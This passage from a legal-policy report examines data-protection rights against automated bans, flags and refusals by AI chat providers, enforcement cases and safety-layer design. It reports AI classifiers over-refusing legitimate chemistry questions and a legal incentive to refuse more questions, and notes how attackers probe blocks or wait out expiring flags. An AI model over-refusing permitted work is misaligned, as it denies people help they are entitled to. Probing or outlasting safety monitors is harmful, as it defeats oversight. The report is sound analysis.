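A company cannot make a significant decision solely by automated means if it relies even partly on "recognised legitimate interests", a lawful basis that the 2025 Act created. This basis covers approved purposes, such as preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, for which a company does not have to weigh its own interests against those of the person affected. Much of a safety layer serves those purposes, but a provider that wants to ban people automatically has to use the ordinary legitimate interests basis and do the weighing.

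The same Act lets the police withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. Article 22C contains no such exception for companies. A similar rule would suit a provider that fears alerting a dangerous user, because a prompt human check would partly make up for the missing notice. But a provider could easily abuse the rule if it alone decided when secrecy was necessary.

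The UK position could change quickly. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, further define meaningful human involvement and specify decisions that do or do not have a similarly significant effect. They could use this power to settle whether closing a chat account is significant. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgments but do not have to follow them, because both came after the UK left the EU.

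Readers should check the date of any UK guidance, because the regulator's pages on online safety and content moderation may still describe the three old exceptions. A provider that follows those pages may be more cautious than the law now requires, and a user may quote them to accuse the provider of breaking a rule that Parliament has replaced.

### Quebec, Brazil, South Korea and California

Quebec's private-sector privacy law covers fully automated decisions even if their effect isn't significant. Since September 2023, section 12.1 has required a company that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing of personal information to tell the person so by the time it communicates the decision. If the person asks, the company must disclose the information it used and the reasons and main factors behind the decision. It must also let the person put their case to an employee who can review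 the decision.

The man whose assistant refused to locate a photograph because he had earlier been angry with his former wife would have a stronger claim in Quebec than in the EU. A single refusal like this is probably too minor for Article 22 to apply. Quebec's law covers minor decisions too, although he might still have to show that the refusal was a decision about him. This broad coverage is practical because section 12.1 doesn't make such decisions unlawful and only requires the company to explain them and listen to the person affected.

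Brazil's data protection law also has a lower threshold than the GDPR. Under Article 20, people can request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions that define their personal, professional, consumer or credit profile. An account score built from months of conversations may fit that description. The company must explain its criteria and procedures on request, subject to trade secrets. If it withholds them as trade secrets, the regulator may audit the system for discrimination.

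Brazilian law does not require a human to carry out the review. It originally required a natural person, but the government removed those words in 2018, and the president vetoed an attempt to restore a similar rule in 2019. A provider could therefore argue that a second language model may decide a Brazilian user's appeal, which Article 22(3) of the GDPR would not permit. If the second model makes the same errors as the first, the user gains little from the review.

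Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. They cannot refuse if the company based the decision on consent, a law or a contract, so a provider would probably argue that its terms of service prevent users from refusing most bans. People can also request an explanation of a fully automated decision, even if it does not significantly affect their rights or duties. The chemist might therefore be unable to refuse an automatic ban but could still ask why it happened.

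The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making apply only to decisions that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses already using automated decision-making technology for those decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules give people notice, access to information about the logic used and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. A company does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision.

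California's list does not include closing a chat account, even if the user depends on the account for work. A freelancer who loses the tool might fail to finish a job, but the provider has not denied her the job. The result would be different if a recruitment company rejected applicants because an assistant had flagged their answers. The closed list makes the law more predictable than the GDPR's general test, but it excludes some people who suffer the same loss as those it covers.

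| Law | What triggers the right | Is a reason owed? | Must a person review? | Are chat assistants covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and related rights | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, on request | Yes, on request, under the contract and consent exceptions | Yes |
| DSA, Article 17 | A restriction because content is illegal or breaks the terms | Yes, without a request | No | Disputed |
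| DSA, Article 20 | A complaint about such a restriction on an online platform | Yes, for the result of the complaint | Qualified staff must supervise | Perhaps only public features |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | Yes, on request | No | Rarely |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Information about the decision | Yes, on request | Yes |
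| Quebec, section 12.1 | Any exclusively automated decision | Notice without a request, reasons on request | Staff able to review it must hear the person | Yes |
| Brazil, Article 20 | A solely automated decision affecting the person's interests | Criteria and procedures, on request | No, a machine may review | Yes |
| South Korea, Article 37-2 | A fully automated decision, with a significant effect for the right to refuse | Yes, on request | Possibly, if the person successfully refuses the decision | Yes |
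| California's rules | A decision on a closed list | Information about the logic, on request | Only if the company offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Rarely |

When an account flag is hidden, it matters a great deal whether the provider must disclose it without being asked. A Brazilian user may have a right to know the criteria behind a flag, but she is unlikely to ask about one she has not noticed. Quebec's duty to announce an automated decision is more useful to a user there, but it is tied to the moment when the company communicates the decision. A provider that silently tightens someone's filters could argue that this moment never comes. Article 17 of the DSA leaves less room for that argument. It requires the provider to give reasons even if the user does not ask for them, and the Amsterdam court applied it to a restriction that X had never announced.

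## Enforcement and remedies

### The Dutch fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. Meta's fine concerned data transfers to the United States, so Uber's is the largest for a breach of Article 22.

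Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to a permanent one. The regulator found that no person was involved in any of these decisions. It also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

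Uber disputes much of this. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many people the systems affected.

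The maximum fine for such breaches is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so PPC Land calculates that the maximum was about €1.78 billion and that the fine was 46% of it. The regulator did not divide the fine between its two findings, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was for the Article 22 breach.

Uber has appealed, and no court has ruled yet, so the amount may well change. By May 2026, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was being challenged.

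### How much of the Uber decision applies to chat assistants

The finding about suspected fraud is the most relevant to a chat provider. Uber's software detected a pattern that might indicate misuse and deactivated the account before anyone had reviewed it. A provider does something similar if it automatically suspends a user when a classifier flags their activity as possible malware writing. The regulator treated Uber's temporary deactivations as Article 22 decisions, so a provider should not assume that a suspension is harmless because it is temporary. Permanent deactivation for low ratings resembles an automatic ban when an account's score reaches a limit, although Uber's scores came from passengers and a chat assistant's come from classifiers.

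The comparison with the drivers is weakest on loss of income. CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart, considers the effect serious because a blocked driver can no longer take rides or earn money. Most people suspended from a chat assistant lose a convenience. A freelance developer whose provider bans her during a client's project is closer to the drivers, but she loses a tool and still has access to her customers.

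The regulator considered the loss of the income drivers earned through Uber a significant effect, even though some could presumably have driven for a competitor. This helps her because it further supports the view that having alternatives does not by itself make an effect insignificant.

The European Data Protection Board's summary does not discuss whether Uber could have relied on its contracts with drivers. A chat provider would most want guidance on that question, because the contract exception is its best defence of an automatic ban. The appeal may provide some guidance.

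### Italy's fines on OpenAI and Replika

Regulators have also acted against AI companies, but over different parts of the GDPR. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante alleged that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of a data breach in March 2023;
- not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data;
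- given people too little information in its privacy policy;
- had no system for checking users' ages;
- not carried out an earlier order to run an information campaign.

The judgment by the Tribunale di Roma (2026) sets out the articles behind these allegations, and Article 22 is not among them.

The court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. The deciding issue was the GDPR's one-stop shop, under which the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act in its own country. In February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment.

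The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that OpenAI had completed before then, and said it had sent Ireland its files on the continuing ones. The court held that the Garante should have transferred the whole case because it had not yet taken a final decision. This was the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, and the court did not need to consider the others, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*.

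In 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. The grounds were similar: no proper legal basis, an inadequate privacy policy and no effective age checks. That case did not concern Article 22 either.

Several other regulators opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, but by March 2026 none had published a final decision about its launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Regulators have achieved more by other means. Ireland's regulator went to court in August 2024 to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Complaints in Poland and Austria concerned false information that ChatGPT had produced about people. All these disputes were about what goes into a model or what comes out of it, not how a provider treats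 its users.

### A lawsuit over a restored account

In the best-known lawsuit over a chat assistant's ban, the plaintiff wanted the ban to stay. In April 2026 a Californian woman, suing as Jane Doe, claimed that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. According to the lawsuit, as described in The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, OpenAI's automated checks had locked him out over suspected activity involving "mass casualty weapons", but an employee later restored his access. Gadget Review's *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI first rejected his appeal, then reversed itself the next day with an apology.

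Doe's *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked the court to bar the alleged stalker from all OpenAI products and to make OpenAI ensure that he had not opened new accounts. OpenAI had by then suspended his account again. On 13 April, within about a week of the lawsuit, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep it locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Gadget Review objects that the court cut off the man's access without hearing from him.

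The case could affect how providers review bans elsewhere, although Article 22 does not apply to a dispute between Californians under American law. A lawyer quoted in the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* considered the employee's decision to restore the account "significantly harder to defend" than the AI's behaviour. If that is right, wrongly restoring an account can expose a company to a large claim, whereas it rarely faces trouble for wrongly upholding a ban. Reviewers may learn to uphold bans when in doubt, which would make their authority to reverse them less real.

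### Why there is no Article 22 case yet

No court or regulator appears to have ruled under Article 22 on a chat assistant's ban, flag or refusal, and no such complaint seems to be public. Bans are common, however. Anthropic alone closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026.

Part of the explanation is that people do not know their rights. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five residents had not heard of the right to human intervention, though most had. A bigger obstacle is probably that users cannot complain about a flag or a stricter filter they have not noticed, and those who notice a ban often cannot tell whether a person was involved.

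The stakes are also low for most people, and the strongest cases tend to end before they reach court. A provider that has obviously made a mistake can restore the account, which leaves the user little reason to sue. The Uber drivers were unusual because they had lost their earnings and had organisations to help them. Banned chat users are scattered and mostly do not know each other.

Regulators and courts have meanwhile faced pressure to make providers restrict access more tightly. The Garante fined OpenAI and Luka partly because children could get access too easily, and Doe sued OpenAI for restoring a dangerous man's access. Nobody with comparable influence has advocated for people whom a provider wrongly denied access.

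The absence of cases is weak evidence of whether Article 22 applies. ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, and the French drivers who complained about Uber in 2020 waited about six years for a decision on Article 22.

### Starting with an access request

The freelance developer should first appeal to the provider and ask for a person to review the ban. She should send an access request at the same time, because the answer may help her appeal and will be evidence if the appeal fails. She does not need a lawyer and normally pays nothing. The provider usually has one month to answer the access request, but can add two months if the request is complex.

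A specific request is harder to answer with a link to a privacy policy. A user could ask for every flag and score on their account, the dates and conversations behind them, whether a person made the decision, and who else received the information. If they can still log in, they should also export their conversations before the provider deletes them.

The Dutch regulator fined Uber €10 million in 2023, partly because the company had made it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to get their data, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*.

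### Complaining to a regulator

If the provider ignores her or gives a poor answer, she can complain to the data protection authority where she lives, where she works or where the breach happened. Complaining is also free. If she lived in Milan and complained to the Italian authority, the Garante, about a provider whose main EU establishment is in Dublin, as OpenAI's is, the Garante would pass her complaint to the Irish regulator. The Irish regulator would investigate and send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which could object before it became final. The Garante would remain her point of contact, and she could go to court if the responsible authority gave her no news for three months.

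Irish law also lets the regulator try to settle a complaint amicably. For someone who only wants her account back, a settlement after a few months may be more useful than a formal ruling years later.

The drivers' case shows how slow a formal ruling can be. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained on their behalf in 2020. The Dutch regulator began investigating in April 2021 after its French counterpart forwarded the complaint, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. The Dutch regulator fined Uber in 2023 over the information it gave drivers, in 2024 over data transfers, and in 2026 over automated decisions. The three fines total about €1.12 billion, but none of that money compensates the drivers.

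A new EU regulation should shorten cross-border investigations. It gives the lead regulator 15 months for most cases and up to 12 more for the most complex, but it applies only from April 2027.

Besides imposing fines, a regulator can order a company to answer an access request or to stop making a type of decision automatically. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld such an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

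### Going to court

The developer can also sue where she lives or where the provider is established, without first complaining to a regulator. A court can order the provider to hand over information and set a penalty for each day it delays, as the Amsterdam court did with Twitter in Mekić's case.

These penalties can grow quickly. After the 2023 rulings on Uber, two drivers went back to court because Uber still had not given them enough information about the automated flags on their accounts. Uber cited trade secrets and the need to protect its anti-fraud systems as reasons for withholding it. By then the penalties had passed €584,000, according to the case note *Uber Technologies, Inc*. Under Dutch law, the person who won the order receives the money. In some other countries, including Germany, it goes to the state, so a claimant there has less to gain when a company does not comply.

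The developer is less certain to get her account back. Article 22 lets her challenge a decision that no person took, but it gives her no right to an account. If she wins, the provider can have a competent member of staff examine the case properly and then ban her again. She would still have a fair chance to persuade that person, which is valuable if the classifier was wrong.

Speed is also a problem, because her client may not wait a month. Courts in many countries can issue interim orders within days or weeks, as the Californian court did for Doe. But it is harder to persuade a judge to restore a possibly dangerous user's access than to keep it blocked.

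### Damages

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial loss and for harm such as distress. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the Austrian postal service, that a person must prove that a breach of the GDPR caused them damage, though the damage does not have to be serious.

Awards for distress or loss of control are usually small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for Facebook users whose data strangers had scraped. Compensation for financial losses can be much higher, as it was for Vandendriessche's advertising bills in Ghent.

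If the ban causes the developer to lose a €2,400 contract, but she could have finished the work with a rival's tool for €40 and one lost day, which she values at €400, the provider will argue that it owes her at most €440. Easy access to competitors may therefore matter more to the size of her claim than to whether Article 22 applies.

She also has to show that the breach caused her loss. If the breach was banning her without human review, the provider can argue that a careful reviewer would have banned her anyway. That argument is weak if the provider restored her account as soon as somebody read the conversation, and much stronger if she had broken the rules.

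| Route | Example | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order for information | Mekić against Twitter | Under nine months from his request to the first ruling, two and a half years to the appeal ruling | Access to his data, with a penalty of €4,000 a day for delay |
| Small claim under the DSA | Mekić against Twitter | Under nine months from the restriction | $1.87 |
| Damages | Vandendriessche against Meta | More than three years from the start of the shadowban | €27,279 |
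| Complaint to a regulator | French drivers against Uber | About six years to the Article 22 fine | €824,990,000, none of it for the drivers |

These are cases that people won, often with unusual persistence or expertise, so a typical user should expect less.

### Collective claims

When each person's loss is too small to justify a lawsuit, an organisation can sue for all of them. The Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International has sued Uber on behalf of everyone who has driven for it in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom since December 2020. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation's summary of its claim, argues that Uber breaks Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for each trip and decides who gets which trip. The claim does not concern deactivated accounts. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which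 helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a separate claim after the fine.

WIE International wants Uber to stop these practices, destroy the data it used for them and compensate the drivers. It commissioned the economics consultancy Oxera to estimate the drivers' losses from trip records they had obtained through access requests. In the Dutch data, hourly earnings fell for 48% of drivers, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, they fell for 66.7%, with an average loss of £5,337. These are preliminary figures from one side of the dispute, and Uber will no doubt contest whether its software caused the fall.

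Chat users would find it harder to organise a claim over bans, because each ban depends on what a particular person wrote. A hidden practice that affects everyone in the same way, such as giving flagged accounts a weaker model, would be more suitable for a claim. Users would still need evidence that the practice existed, which many individual access requests could provide.

A collective claim can also seek to change a company's procedures without seeking damages. In October 2026, a Milan court gave Google until 15 November to let people submit supporting documents with requests to remove search results about them, and to give understandable reasons when it refused, according to Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio, il Tribunale di Milano ordina a Google* (2026). That case concerned the right to be forgotten, which has its own rules. But a similar order requiring a chat provider to accept evidence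 and explain rejected appeals would help far more wrongly banned users than a payment to one of them.

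## Designing safety layers that respect these rights

Fines and court orders usually come years after a ban, so users depend more on how a provider builds its safety layer than on what they might win afterwards. Article 25 of the GDPR also requires companies to design data protection into their systems. A provider can comply and keep its automatic safeguards, but each design choice reduces safety or privacy, or costs money.

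### Blocking a message before restricting an account

When a classifier is wrong, a blocked reply usually does the least harm. The user loses one answer and can rephrase the question, and a block that depends only on the text is probably not a decision about a person. Restricting the account can usually wait until several messages show signs of misuse. Waiting reduces safety because a determined attacker gets more attempts and learns a little from each block.

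Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. OpenAI has not defined the warning signs or published how many chats it ends or accounts it pauses, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

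People who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material may get a warning, then possibly a temporary suspension, and may permanently lose their accounts after repeated violations, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* adds that the company's interventions point people towards help.

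Gradual penalties protect users only if each strike is based on new evidence. Suppose a novelist spends a month on a book narrated by a killer, and the system ends four of her chats. It has made the same mistake four times, because all four chats are about the same manuscript. The provider should count those chats as one strike, or have a person review them before it suspends the account. Some messages, such as a detailed plan to attack a named person, are serious enough to justify a suspension on their own.

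### An invented example with two classifiers

The numbers in this example are invented. A provider has 10 million users, and 1 in 10,000 of them seeks dangerous help. A small classifier checks everyone, flagging 95% of the users who seek dangerous help and 0.1% of the rest. A larger classifier then rechecks the flagged users, keeping 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones. Finally, human reviewers decide whom to ban, and they are right 95% of the time for both correctly and falsely flagged users.

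| | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the small classifier | 950 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Still flagged by the larger classifier | 855 | About 200 | 81% |
| Banned by reviewers | About 812 | About 10 | 99% |

The small classifier wrongly flags only one harmless user in a thousand, but harmless users are so numerous that they make up more than nine in ten of the people it flags. An automatic ban at this point would exclude 9,999 harmless users. Blocking one reply would do each of them little harm, so a blocked reply is about the most this classifier's result can justify.

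About four in five of the flags that remain after the larger classifier runs are correct. That is accurate enough for a short suspension but not for a permanent ban, which would still exclude about 200 harmless people. Appeals might not help many of them, since only seven would ask for a review if they appealed as rarely as Anthropic's banned users.

The larger classifier also makes human review practical. At 15 minutes each, 1,055 cases take about 264 hours, while the original 10,949 would take more than 2,700. Reviewers of the original cases would see about ten harmless users for every dangerous one and might start dismissing cases out of habit. Once the larger classifier has filtered the cases, most are real, so the risk is that reviewers start approving bans just as automatically. If they approved every case, they would ban 200 harmless people instead of ten.

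The extra accuracy reduces safety. The larger classifier clears 95 dangerous users without human review, and the reviewers wrongly clear about 43 more. With the 50 that the small classifier missed, about 188 of the 1,000 dangerous users keep their accounts.

The results also depend heavily on the assumed share of dangerous users and on the assumption that the two classifiers make different mistakes. If dangerous users were ten times rarer, reviewers would receive about 86 correct flags and the same 200 false ones, so seven flags in ten would be wrong. The larger classifier might also repeat the small one's mistakes, especially if both came from the same family of models. If it kept 20% of the false flags, reviewers would see about 2,000 harmless users and 855 dangerous ones.

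### What published error rates show

Real error rates vary too much between subjects for a single figure of 0.1% to describe them. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested classifiers on ordinary chemistry questions from two language model benchmarks. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, which resemble school and university exams, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, which are at graduate level. If the chemist who develops nerve agent sensors asked 40 questions of the harder kind, she could expect about ten false flags.

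Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes and were just as hard to bypass. The researchers concluded that the main problem was a limited understanding of chemistry and that better models could reduce it. This supports using a larger model for the second check, which covers only a small part of the traffic.

Rates on real traffic are much lower, because few people ask graduate-level chemistry questions. The same paper reports that the classifiers increased refusals on this traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. Its system screens every exchange with classifiers that need little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more.

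These rates are per message or question, while the invented example counts users. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, someone who sends 300 harmless messages has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag. If a provider with 10 million such users restricted accounts after one flag, it would wrongly restrict about 2.6 million of them.

### Temporary holds before permanent bans

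Human review delays action against a real attacker only if the account stays open during the review. With a temporary hold, the system suspends the account immediately, and a person then decides whether to ban the user. In the invented example, all 855 dangerous users who reach this point lose access as quickly as they would under an automatic ban. The 200 harmless users also lose access, but most get it back after perhaps two days.

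A hold can still harm someone in the middle of paid work. The provider could reduce that harm by letting users read and export their old conversations during the hold, except those the classifier flagged. The freelance developer could then retrieve her code and continue with another tool.

The provider has to pay for reviewers on nights and weekends, or holds will last much longer than promised. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing conversations it was supposed to read. A hold that nobody reviews for two months is close to an automatic ban, and a court would probably treat it as one.

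The provider should decide in advance what happens to a suspended account if reviewers miss the deadline. An account suspended for suspected spam could reopen, and one suspended for suspected weapons research could reopen with the dangerous subject still blocked. Neither option is safe when a user may be about to attack someone, so reviewers should read those cases first. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a similar arrangement, in which conversations about plans to harm others go to a small trained team with the authority to ban accounts.

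### Reviewers who read private conversations

Human review protects users from mistakes, but a stranger has to read what they wrote. The Pulitzer Center article begins with a woman who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. A second automatic check by the larger classifier protects privacy as well as accounts. In the invented example, it would cut the number of harmless people whose conversations reviewers open from 9,999 to 200.

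OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and have confidentiality duties. Because they also consider the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, they may need to read much more than the flagged message.

A provider can reduce how much of a user's conversations a reviewer reads by asking the user for an explanation. If a chemist attaches a letter from her employer, the reviewer may not need to search months of her conversations. Asking works badly with people who lie well, and it warns someone planning an attack. The privacy objection to human review is weaker on appeal, because the user has asked for a person to look at the case.

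Privacy is also a weak excuse for refusing human review if a provider lets people read conversations for other reasons. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of which contain sensitive information, to improve OpenAI's models. Safety review can still feel more intrusive because the reviewer suspects the user of something and can close the account.

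### Logs that a reviewer can use

A reviewer can correct a mistake only if the provider has kept the evidence. For each restriction, a useful log contains:

- the messages that triggered it, and the rule they seemed to break;
- the score, the threshold and the version of the classifier;
- what the system did, and what it told the user;
- what the reviewer opened, how long the review took and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed.

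Providers replace their models often, so without the classifier's version, nobody can repeat the check to find out which conversation caused the flag. The reviewer's part of the log matters if the user goes to court, since Uber lost largely because it could not show what its staff had contributed.

A reviewer should be able to open the original message behind each claim in a safety summary, because the summary is a poor substitute for it. OpenAI uses short safety summaries to carry context from one ChatGPT conversation to another. It reports that in more than 4,000 evaluations, these summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. It considers them generally accurate and says ChatGPT responded safely more often in tests about suicide and harm to others. But an average factuality score of 4.34 leaves room for errors, and a summary that attributes a fictional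 character's threat to the user could affect how the assistant treats that user for weeks.

These logs also create a privacy risk, because they gather a user's most alarming messages in one place, where a hacker or a curious employee could find them. A user who deletes a conversation may also reasonably expect it to be gone. The provider could store the logs separately, limit who can open them, and delete them once the restriction on the user and the time for an appeal have ended.

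### The opposite mistake at Tumbler Ridge

Most of these measures protect harmless people from excessive action by a provider, but a provider can also do too little about someone dangerous. In June 2025, OpenAI closed a person's ChatGPT account but did not tell the police about it. On 10 February 2026, that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, as The Canadian Press (2026) reports in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

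Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. Decoder.ca's *OpenAI Debated Police Warning in Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees discussed the account, which contained descriptions of violent scenarios, and that some wanted to notify the authorities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not notifying them, according to DW.

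The classifier worked and people reviewed its result, but their review did not prevent what now looks like a serious mistake. A provider should therefore not treat human review as proof that a decision is right. The ban came about eight months before the shooting, so the problem was not that OpenAI waited for a review before it acted.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria. Reviewers can now recognise a risk even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it under these rules, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much hindsight affects that statement. The letter dates the new criteria only to "several months ago", and Global News reported that OpenAI had not answered its question about exactly when they changed.

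More flexible criteria will probably catch more people who are planning violence, and also more who are angry, unwell or writing fiction. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The number also does not show how many referrals concerned a real threat. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The most useful figure it could include is the number of referrals in which the police found nothing to worry about.

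The shooting also showed the limits of a ban. After the police released the perpetrator's name, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for detecting returning users had missed. A ban removes one account and makes it harder for the provider to notice that someone is becoming more dangerous. Leaving the account open to watch its owner would be worse in most cases, since the assistant might keep helping a dangerous person. For cases just below the threshold for a referral, a provider could ask a different reviewer to re-examine the case after a few weeks and check for new accounts. The provider would then have to keep sensitive records about people who may have done nothing illegal.

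Nobody outside OpenAI can yet properly judge whether its decision in June 2025 was reasonable. British Columbia has sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The provincial privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September 2026, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court. A chat history can contain private information about other people, so a provider may have good reasons not to give it to everyone who asks. But a log that an independent authority can inspect would help both the public and wrongly banned users.

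### A human decision before a report to the police

A person should decide whether to send each report about someone's intentions, even though a case like Tumbler Ridge might seem to support automatic reports. In the invented example, automatically reporting everyone the larger classifier still flagged would mean reporting about 200 harmless people to the police. Reporting everyone the small classifier flagged would mean reporting 9,999 harmless people, and officers would have to search for the dangerous people among all those reported. Human review protects the user from an accusation that the provider cannot take back, and the delay can be short if reviewers are available at all hours.

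Human review takes little time for 200 referrals a quarter, but much more for reports of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Spending five minutes on each would take about 10,500 hours. A provider might have people check every image flagged only by a classifier, but just a sample of the exact matches with known material. That would save most of the work, but the unchecked reports would still carry some legal risk.

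Providers would benefit from a legal threshold for reporting users to the authorities. Fortune (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national rule on when AI companies must alert the authorities about a flagged user. Users would then know the threshold, and companies would not each set their own. However, a company penalized only for missed reports could end up reporting nearly everything, so any such law should also require that a person make the decision and protect companies that reasonably decide not to report.

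### Flags that expire

The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to store it no longer than they need it. A flag that a classifier created and nobody confirmed should therefore expire, perhaps after 30 or 90 days. Otherwise, someone who once asked a strange question, or whose interests have changed, could be treated more strictly for years.

A provider can accidentally keep extending a flag that was meant to end. Suppose it blocks messages scoring 0.8 or more, lowers the threshold to 0.5 for flagged accounts, and extends a flag whenever it blocks another message. It will keep extending the flag of a user whose messages often score 0.6, even though it would allow the same messages from an unflagged account. To avoid this, the provider should extend a flag only for messages it would also have blocked from an unflagged account.

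Letting flags expire reduces safety because an attacker can wait until they are gone. The Tumbler Ridge shooting came about eight months after the ban, longer than either of the periods suggested above. A provider could keep flags for serious violence longer if a person has confirmed them, so that the longer period depends on a person's judgement and not on one classifier's score. It could also have someone review these flags at set intervals.

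### Visible limits and quiet refusals

Labelling a rerouted reply with the name of the model that wrote it takes almost no effort and lets the user check an important answer elsewhere. A throttled user needs to know what the limit is, whether the account's history caused it and when it ends. These notices make it easier for people testing the safeguards to tell when they have triggered one, though a sudden drop in quality often reveals this anyway. A provider worried about bots could state when the limit ends without describing exactly what triggered it.

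The ICO suggests that a service could tell people about automated decision-making in its moderation even when a person was meaningfully involved. This would be useful in chat assistants, where a banned user often cannot tell whether a person or an automated system made the decision.

The law may unintentionally discourage this openness. A provider needs an exception, an explanation and a human reviewer to ban someone automatically, but it usually needs none of these to refuse a question or give a vaguer answer. It could therefore reduce its legal risk by banning fewer people and refusing more questions. The 200 harmless users in the invented example would keep their accounts, but many more chemists would lose useful answers. The chemists would have nothing to appeal, because the provider would not have made a decision about any of them.

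Broad refusals also have advantages. The provider does not have to profile the user, and no stranger has to read the conversation. For example, ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and OpenAI says these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". The disadvantage is that a historian who studies such attacks cannot get an exception by showing that her work is legitimate.

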